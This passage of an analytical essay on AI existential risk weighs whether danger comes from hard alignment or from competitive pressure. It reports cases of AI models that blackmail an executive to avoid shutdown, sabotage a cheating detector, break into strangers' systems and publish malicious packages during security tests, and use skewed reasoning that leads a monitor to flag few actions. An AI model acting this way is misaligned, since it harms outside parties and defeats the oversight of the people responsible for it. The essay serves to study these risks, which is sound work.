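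AI could remove institutions' need for people. Firms now pay wages, workers spend them, and so firms make what workers want to buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, people will have less to spend, and firms will produce more for whoever still has money, including other automated firms. AI systems can also produce huge quantities of stories, arguments and companionship, and the ones that hold people's attention will spread, even if they hold it by exploiting human weaknesses. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or angry.

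Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Automated firms could use their profits to influence the law, and more favorable laws would increase their profits. If people came to admire efficiency above all, they might vote for handing over still more to AI. This could all happen without anyone making an obviously foolish decision.

People hand over decisions all the time without losing control of their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back.

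It is doubtful that people would let things go that far. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without much opposition, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked. People also react to what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Jedlička thinks the mere approach of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict.

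This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, and a strike puts little pressure on an employer that no longer needs workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI that works alone. Resistance would be most effective in that early period, when the harm might still be hard to see.

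### Selection for influence

Kulveit and colleagues also cite Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and argued in 2023 that natural selection could act on AI systems. Selection occurs whenever things are copied with variation and some variants are copied more than others. Companies and armies will keep and copy the systems that help them win, and Hendrycks expects these will often be systems good at gaining influence.

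Suppose 1% of AI agents take on new responsibilities without asking, and customers copy these agents 10% more often than the rest in each round of purchases. These agents would make up half of all agents after about 48 rounds and more than 99% after 100. This could happen without any developer intending it or any agent having power as a goal.

Selection can also favour obedience. People have bred dogs for thousands of years and have mostly made them easier to live with, but breeders can see when a dog bites, and they decide which dogs have puppies. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where one of these conditions is missing, either because the harm falls on someone other than the customer or because AI systems themselves choose which systems to buy and copy.

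### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who pioneered training AI on human feedback, made the main objection to Critch's story in a written exchange with him. He asked how the aim of benefiting shareholders could disappear if all the systems running each firm shared it. An aligned firm, he argued, would also automate everything and produce as much as its competitors, but it would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If they were running out of oxygen, it would work as hard to get them oxygen as to get electricity for its factories. An automated chief executive that foresaw disaster would tell the board.

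Carl Shulman, who worked with Armstrong and Bostrom on their race model, applied the same reasoning to governments. He argued that honest and highly capable advisers would tell the leaders of the great powers that they and everyone else were about to die. Those powers are few enough to bargain with each other and strong enough to make companies comply, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman allowed that the outcome could differ if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

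Critch answered by describing how an obedient AI chief executive might drift from its board's wishes. At first it meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Critch places the failure in the bargaining between companies' boards, because every board wishes the others would stop doing this but they never reach an agreement, and competition law may even forbid one.

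He also warned against treating "almost aligned" as "aligned". If a system has a 99.99% chance of making each decision as its owner would wish, it has a 37% chance of getting ten thousand independent decisions all right, and practically no chance of getting a million all right.

Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a clear case of misalignment. He also thought competition was too weak to force this drift, because looking after people costs little. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human needs. By Christiano's estimate, that owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about a third.

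Critch accepted that preserving human control would be only a tiny disadvantage in the long run, but worried about the early years, when small advantages might decide who survives. A country that wanted to preserve human control might still copy its rival's most ruthless firms to keep up. Christiano asked why the ruthless firms would be ahead, and they never settled the question. Critch put the chance of extinction this century from such a race to the bottom at 10% or more, compared with about 3% from a takeover by a single system.

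### What "aligned" has to mean

Critch's chief executive follows instructions and satisfies the board one decision at a time. Christiano means a more demanding kind of system, one that serves its owner's long-term interests, volunteers bad news, and gives back control when asked. If every firm had a system like that, Critch's ending would be very hard to reach. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem that *corrigibility* (roughly, a system's letting people correct it) would solve. Critch and Christiano therefore disagree partly about terminology and partly about whether competing firms would wait for the more demanding kind of system.

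The objection also depends on advisers serving people rather than institutions. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the state, whose interests can differ from those of anyone in it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Critics reply that the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this.

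An adviser must be good at forecasting as well as honest. Two obedient military systems might each honestly advise its government to threaten automatic retaliation, and both might be wrong about how the other side would respond. Shulman thought systems powerful enough to run a war would foresee this danger. That is likely if each system is about as good at diplomacy as it is at other tasks, but leaders might see a system excel at logistics and wrongly assume it was just as good at diplomacy.

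Even perfect advice would not always be enough. In the earlier two-player game, honest advisers who saw a 5% risk of catastrophe would have to recommend building, even though both players would do better if both waited. At a 20% risk they could help much more, because each side would then wait if it trusted the other to wait. The advisers in Christiano's objection must therefore also help their owners make agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite aligned advice, although he thought they probably wouldn't.

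Defenders and critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* also disagree about whether keeping people in charge is a continuing disadvantage. Defenders imagine two teams that each ask their AI for as much power as possible, but only the second insists on staying in charge. They expect the first team to win and then lose control of its AI. Critics answer that if alignment is solved, the second team's AI can pursue power just as effectively and let its owners decide how to use that power, so each team has about an even chance of winning.

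The critics get a different result if alignment is unsolved. Suppose the careful team is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and spends one month on alignment work that has a 50% chance of success. It wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance, so its chance of winning with an aligned system is one in six. But this disadvantage comes from the unfinished alignment work, and once that work is done, obedience barely holds the team back.

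This is a strong reply to the claim that *all* humans would lose power to obedient machines. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe from misalignment. The reply is much less reassuring for people who own no AI company, because those who have lost their jobs and live on investments or benefits rely on a state that no longer needs them.

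### Dangerous owners

Christiano's objection assumes that the people giving the orders want humanity to survive. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power that a superintelligence gives to whoever holds it. He treats a system going rogue as one example of this broader problem.

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a deadly virus. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, developed chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people in its attacks. The cult had limited success, but a superintelligence could give such groups the competence they usually lack.

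A developer can train its system to refuse, but Nielsen doubts that refusals will protect anyone for long, because armed forces will want versions without the limits and others will remove them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars. Useful knowledge is also hard to separate from dangerous knowledge. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but it also helped people build nuclear weapons.

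The argument is most worrying if there is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to kill most or all of humanity. This is a more extreme version of Bostrom's black ball, which could be expensive and difficult to make. If each holder of such a recipe had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk that someone would use it would be about 0.1% with ten holders and about 39% with five thousand.

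Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists, and Nielsen admits that people's intuitions about it differ widely. Societies also adapt to dangerous technologies. Anyone can start a fire, but the United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year preventing and containing them, and most fires do limited damage. Scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise, publicly gave up the work when they saw the danger. Nielsen expects this adaptation to go well at first, but he fears that a superintelligence would produce new dangers faster than institutions could respond.

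Nielsen also thinks alignment research can make matters worse. Christiano's work on human feedback helped make ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that success drew money and talent into the AI race. The researcher Steven Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, aligning it matters most. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of making the world safe, and that companies will pay for that part anyway.

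### Danger without hostile goals

These arguments don't assume that training gives AI systems unintended goals or that such goals lead them to seize power, but they do depend on how capable AI becomes. Critch's and Kulveit's arguments depend on AI being able to replace nearly all human labour and judgement. Earlier machines took over some kinds of work, but people moved to others, and employers and governments still needed them. Nielsen's argument depends on AI making mass destruction much easier.

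Suppose the careful team with no close rivals succeeds, and its superintelligence obeys. Critch's process doesn't start, because a board with no competitors can keep holding its meetings. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe might start anyway, since a government could stop needing its citizens just because machines were cheaper and more reliable. Nielsen would expect trouble once other people learned to copy the system. So good conditions would have to last long after the team finished its work.

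The earlier example used invented figures of 90% for the risk without a solution to alignment and 5% for the risk with one. If these arguments are right, 5% is too low. If it were 30% instead, an 80% chance of finding a solution in time would mean a total risk of 42% rather than 22%, and even a guaranteed solution would leave a 30% risk. Better institutions might lower that remaining risk, for example by limiting what firms may automate or who may use the most powerful systems. If no feasible institutions could, *P*(best) would stay high for reasons other than the difficulty of alignment.

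## Evidence from AI behaviour and company conduct

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can measure *P*(actual) or *P*(best) directly. Researchers can only change the conditions for current models and see whether misbehaviour stops. Misbehaviour is evidence for the default account if it continues when developers have plenty of time and use the best methods they know, and for the circumstance account if it stops when someone takes more care or removes a source of pressure.

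Both inferences are indirect. A fault may be easy to fix in today's models only because the models are weak, and a fault that no current method can fix may have a simple solution that nobody has found. Experimenters also mostly change a model's instructions or tools rather than the rivalry and haste that cause the danger according to the circumstance account. Their results are relevant to that account only when a less hurried developer would have made the same change before releasing the model.

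Much less evidence was available a few years ago. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. In one case, an agent that scored points for hitting targets along a boat race went round in circles instead of finishing. But the review found no public example of a misaligned system seeking power, possibly because the systems of the time did not pursue goals persistently enough. That limitation applies less now that models work on a single task for a day or more.

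### Laboratory tests

In June 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of sixteen models from several companies. Each model handled the email of a fictional firm and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

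Models from rival companies behaved alike, so one careless developer cannot explain the results. But all these companies were competing, so the test cannot show how a model from a developer without rivals would behave. Lynch and colleagues had also designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no such case in real use. In one version, explicit instructions against this kind of conduct cut the rate from 96% to 37%, a large improvement, but 37% would still be unacceptable to anyone using the model.

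*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), another Anthropic study, examined where such behaviour might come from. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating would earn a high score. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of runs.

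The researchers repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission.

Such an easy remedy supports the circumstance account, because any developer with time to look for it could use it. But the experiment also shows how ordinary training can produce tendencies that nobody intended. When the researchers tried a standard remedy, training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks independently. A developer under time pressure might have stopped there, as might one with plenty of time who tested only conversations.

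Models do not take every chance to misbehave. Hopman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, put models in realistic situations where they could gain by secretly protecting themselves or acquiring resources, and found very little scheming. Adding instructions written to make a model more independent and goal-driven could produce a lot of scheming, but instructions taken from real products rarely did. Even the scheming they produced was fragile, and in one case removing a single tool cut it from 59% of runs to 3%.

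In Woodward's terms, this behaviour is highly sensitive to background conditions. This sensitivity is encouraging only if developers can tell which conditions matter, but Hopman and colleagues found that closer oversight sometimes increased scheming.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for sabotage of safety research by four leading models and confirmed no instances (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). AISI points out that it is much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than whether it can. A model that never sabotages research in a test might still do so in a situation the test didn't cover.

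### Four break-ins

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found four such incidents. In each, the model was doing a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice network to find hidden information. An outside partner had built the exercise. The model was told there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open.

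The setting contributed a good deal to what followed. Anthropic had switched off the filters that stop its released models from hacking, as is usual in such tests. The instructions did not list the systems the model was allowed to attack. Two of the exercises also became impossible partway through. In one, the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried seven more times during the session and also broke into a stranger's machine.

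*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, described the three incidents the company then knew about as closer to operational failures. The models had often written that the internet around them was a simulation, and Anthropic took this as a sign that they believed it. By September, the company thought the models had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

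The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it. They probably all belonged to security firms that scan new packages, and the model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter its database. Anthropic later showed the evidence the model had encountered, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at about 1% of its steps.

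Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with small changes. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, but no less likely to go ahead. A single line stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since.

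Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In the unaltered replay, it interacted with the company's site in about 69% of runs. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. When an unreleased research model was told that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of discovering that its target had gone.

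Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is probably right, but the open connection does not explain why the models used it to attack strangers. Different models ignored different warnings in much the same setting, so their training must be part of the cause.

The Mythos 5 incident is also a small example of power-seeking. The model tried to obtain accounts, a phone number, money and other people's credentials to finish its exercise. This supports the claim that a capable system will often seek some power as a means to its goal, but not the much stronger claim, which Thorstad doubts, that such systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Anthropic found no sign that any of the four models had goals beyond the exercise, hid what it had done or worked with other models.

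### The British case

The other well-studied case came from AISI itself. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this case differed from Anthropic's own incidents because the testers had provided internet access on purpose. They had also turned off the filters against hacking.

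Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models from the two companies, which nobody had told to avoid the internet, took 19 actions against outsiders. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

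Some observers blamed the test. The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised that models with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. Better monitoring might well have stopped the attack, but it would not have changed the model's readiness to attack.

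*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied that readiness by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

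After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside its task. But even after all 16, it attacked in every run when the researchers let it continue. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

When asked, the model would therefore answer that it was about to harm a real person, but this information had no measurable effect on what it did, while a direct order had a large effect. Developers can give such orders only for dangers they have thought of. For the rest they need the model's own judgement, and these unforeseen cases are the ones that most worry defenders of the default account.

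Five other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though less strongly. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument among the models' arguments that the maintainer was not real, such as inferring from signs of AI coding tools that the maintainer must be an AI. All of them supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks too strongly, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

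Biased reasoning of this kind can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested a Claude-based monitor on the record of the software-package incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A newer monitor that blocks escapes as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Better safeguards would therefore have helped, but a company could have installed one that looked reasonable and remained unprotected.

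### Whether newer models are safer

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Anthropic models | Rate | OpenAI models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
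| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

OpenAI's rate rose as its models became more capable, while Anthropic's rose and then fell to nearly zero. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies would probably have gone further. The later Anthropic models' stated reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

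Anthropic's figures look like good evidence for the circumstance account because a serious fault became rare within a few months, in models at least as capable as the one that had it. But the newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that the exercise was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not say whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at noticing tests.

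Suppose Mythos 5.1 had exactly the same tendencies as Mythos 5 but never attacked when it recognised a test. It would have to recognise about 99.5% of the exercises for the attack rate to fall from 60% to 0.3%. That seems high but not impossible, since a model does not write down everything that influences it.

Anthropic's own version of the exercise gave much worse results. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted more kinds of act, including faking an identity, and used an automated examiner designed to provoke bad behaviour. Since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored about 1% or less on one test and about a third on the other, neither result is strong evidence of how often they would do such things in ordinary use.

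The newer models took these harmful actions only when they had stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In the blackmail experiment, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Models seem to behave worse if they think a simulation is a harmless game, and better if they think it is a test of their character. A test can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

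There is some evidence about why Mythos 5 did so badly. Anthropic had trained two versions. One practised on impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only by accepting that it could not finish. The other was trained without these tasks. Anthropic had doubts about them, since there were weak signs that they made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. Employees found the second version much more usable, so it became Mythos 5.

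Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. It later trained a comparison version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of them. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the comparison version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1.

Anthropic clearly gave up some safety to make its product more usable. Competition for users may have made usability seem more important, but Anthropic blames imperfect information and does not mention its rivals here. A developer with no competitors could have made the same choice, though it would have had more time to find out what the exercises did before deciding.

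Other parts of Anthropic's investigation fit the default account better. Its tests before release did not reveal how severe the problem was, and even with full access to the training records it could not find a single root cause. The company thinks current methods can probably fix the faults it found, but it describes reliably aligning extremely powerful future models as an unsolved technical problem.

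### The same models in different arrangements

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on software and consulting tasks, and investigated why the teams sometimes acted less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also happens among people, as when everyone in an office assumes that somebody else has reported the broken lift. Agents in teams checked for problems less often, and were more likely to ignore them or pass them on.

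Letting the agents discuss their work or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for safety did, as did having a coordinator write down the safety requirements for everyone. The improvement came from how the team was organised, not from a new way to control what training produces.

*Worse Together* (November 2026), by Paliskara and colleagues, bears more directly on the argument about competition. They simulated four situations in which users shared a limited resource. The users as a group did worse when each had their own agent than when one agent served them all. As in Critch's story of automated firms, agents that each serve their own user can produce a result that is bad for everyone.

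These studies are among the most direct evidence that social arrangements matter, but their settings are very different from a race between companies or states. Rival governments, for example, have no manager who can simply appoint a safety lead. Giving everyone the same agent would also be riskier outside a simulation, because whoever controlled the agent would have enormous power, and a single fault in it would affect everyone.

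### Companies under competition

If a race for superintelligence leads to a race to the bottom on safety practices, as Rendall and colleagues fear, then on the circumstance account we should also expect companies to weaken their precautions when rivals press them.

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 in a way that fits this prediction. In 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if adequate safeguards were not ready. The new policy dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear answers, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards.

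Anthropic's argument about other developers is the one a player in a trust dilemma would make if it expected its rival to build advanced AI. Companies rarely describe this mechanism so openly. But the argument is also convenient for a business that profits from carrying on, so it does not prove that Anthropic would stop if the others did. The difficulty of the safeguards is a separate problem, because ending the race would not be enough if no company could provide them even with more time.

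OpenAI has also reportedly shortened its safety testing. The Washington Post (2024), in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, reported that the company squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and invited staff to the launch party before the tests had finished. According to the Financial Times (2025), in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4, and people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o and that automation had made its later tests more efficient. A week leaves little time to investigate surprising results, though faster testing is not necessarily worse, and neither newspaper traced a serious harm to it.

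In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any such decision publicly. Even so, such a rule lets the least cautious company influence how cautious the others are.

Companies do not always give way to pressure. As Kumari describes, in April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations. These included large technology companies, so Anthropic gave up less than it would have by withholding the model from everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published what they found. Both companies also delayed some training in the autumn of 2026. After the break-ins,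 Anthropic published the whole transcript of its worst incident and agreed to give outside investigators access to its records and staff.

Competition therefore makes precautions harder to take, but not impossible. It is hard to tell how much competition adds to the risk, because every leading developer has rivals. AISI offers a partial comparison, since it sells nothing and has no competitors. It still ran a test in which a model could reach strangers' systems, apparently without enough monitoring to stop it, so ordinary mistakes would still happen without a race. Afterwards, though, AISI could change its procedures and spend months investigating the cause without losing customers. The circumstance account expects a developer without rivals to have the same advantage.

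In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought the claim was probably true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to their alignment training and to the company's safeguards. It considered Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence, and it was not sure that its own methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

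If METR is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence for either account over the other. Under both accounts, people stay in control of systems that cannot overpower them, whether the developers are careful or careless. The record so far does not show whether people would stay in control of systems that could overpower them.

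## What each account recommends

On the default account, nobody should build a superintelligence until researchers know how to align one. On the circumstance account, developers can keep working towards it if they move more slowly, let outsiders check their work and face less pressure from rivals. Someone can support both kinds of measure, but one that would help a lot on one account may achieve very little on the other.

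### Why it hardly matters who wins

On the default account, it makes little difference who builds superintelligence first, because a system that nobody can control will not carry out its owner's wishes. The usual argument for racing, that it matters who finishes first, is therefore weak. Suppose a superintelligence built with present methods has a 95% chance of escaping control, whoever builds it. If a democracy builds it before a dictatorship does, the outcome improves in at most 5% of cases. Skipping tests to win would lower that 5%.

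If the chance of losing control were only 10%, the aims of whoever won the race would matter in the other 90% of cases, and a government would have a much better reason to want its own side to win. So two people can agree about how bad a rival is and still disagree about whether to race against it, because one of them thinks alignment is much harder.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI describe how governments could enforce a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses their draft into fifteen short articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would later join. A council, at first just these two, would decide by unanimous consent, and a technical body would handle day-to-day inspection.

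The coalition would limit how much computing goes into training a model. Researchers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

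These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training runs are hard to see from outside, but inspectors can count chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The coalition would monitor this supply chain and use sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find chips that companies already own. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of that size, running at half its top speed, would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The American and Chinese governments would also use their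 own spies and satellites, since neither would trust the other's claims.

A limit on computing would not be enough for long, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

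Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They dislike restricting research and would still allow work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. They think inspectors could enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

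A government accused of cheating would have five days to answer. If its answer did not satisfy the others, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facility with cyber or military force. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, during which the coalition could make sure the country kept no means of building a superintelligence. These rules would be easiest to apply to smaller countries. If the United States or China broke the agreement, it could presumably veto the council's response, and the other would have to decide whether to act alone against a nuclear power.

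The halt would end when the conditions around AI were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They think this could take decades.

The case for a treaty doesn't depend on the whole default account. It depends on the premises that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time and that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal to everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, misuse and mass unemployment. The default account matters most for deciding how long the halt should last. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might lower the risk substantially but might not be enough.

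If the circumstance account is true, the treaty would still prevent a catastrophe for as long as it held, because nobody would be racing. But people would wait much longer than necessary for the benefits of better AI, and governments would gain powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has authoritarian risks, but think the present course has greater ones, since between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. This is a good answer to someone who expects private companies to build superintelligence anyway, but is less convincing to someone who thinks elected governments could supervise a slower programme.

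The proposal may also need updating. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before AI could do much of the work of AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. AI is already speeding up its own development, so that point may be close or already past.

### Research that leaves capabilities alone

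On the default account, a halt is useful only if someone uses the time to solve alignment. That research must also avoid making AI more capable, or it will shorten the time available. Nielsen's example of human feedback, which made chatbots popular and drew money into the race, shows how easily alignment research can advance capabilities. Under MIRI's treaty, the coalition could approve particular training runs for safety work.

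Amodei thinks researchers need capable models to study. He writes that using the models of 2023 to study alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, theoretical work alone would be slow and might concentrate on the wrong problems. MIRI's treaty would let researchers keep studying existing models but not train a stronger one to see whether a remedy still worked.

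That experiment is useful only if a remedy's success in one model is evidence that it will work in the next. On the default account it is very weak evidence, so training the stronger model adds to the danger and gives false reassurance.

Some companies hope that AI will do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues say this might work but would not rely on it. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also need either to trust these systems already or to get honest work from them without that trust. On the circumstance account, this is less of an obstacle because a developer with time could check the work piece by piece.

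### Slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,386 of them have signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Players in a trust dilemma behave this way when they expect their rivals to continue.

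The signers of the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz suggests in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this helped the letter win so much support, because people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger is or when to act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, uses "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to automating AI research, automating it would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow down is a good way to address the risk. They are unsure how much to believe the companies, so they favour preparations that would have few downsides if the danger turned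 out to be exaggerated.

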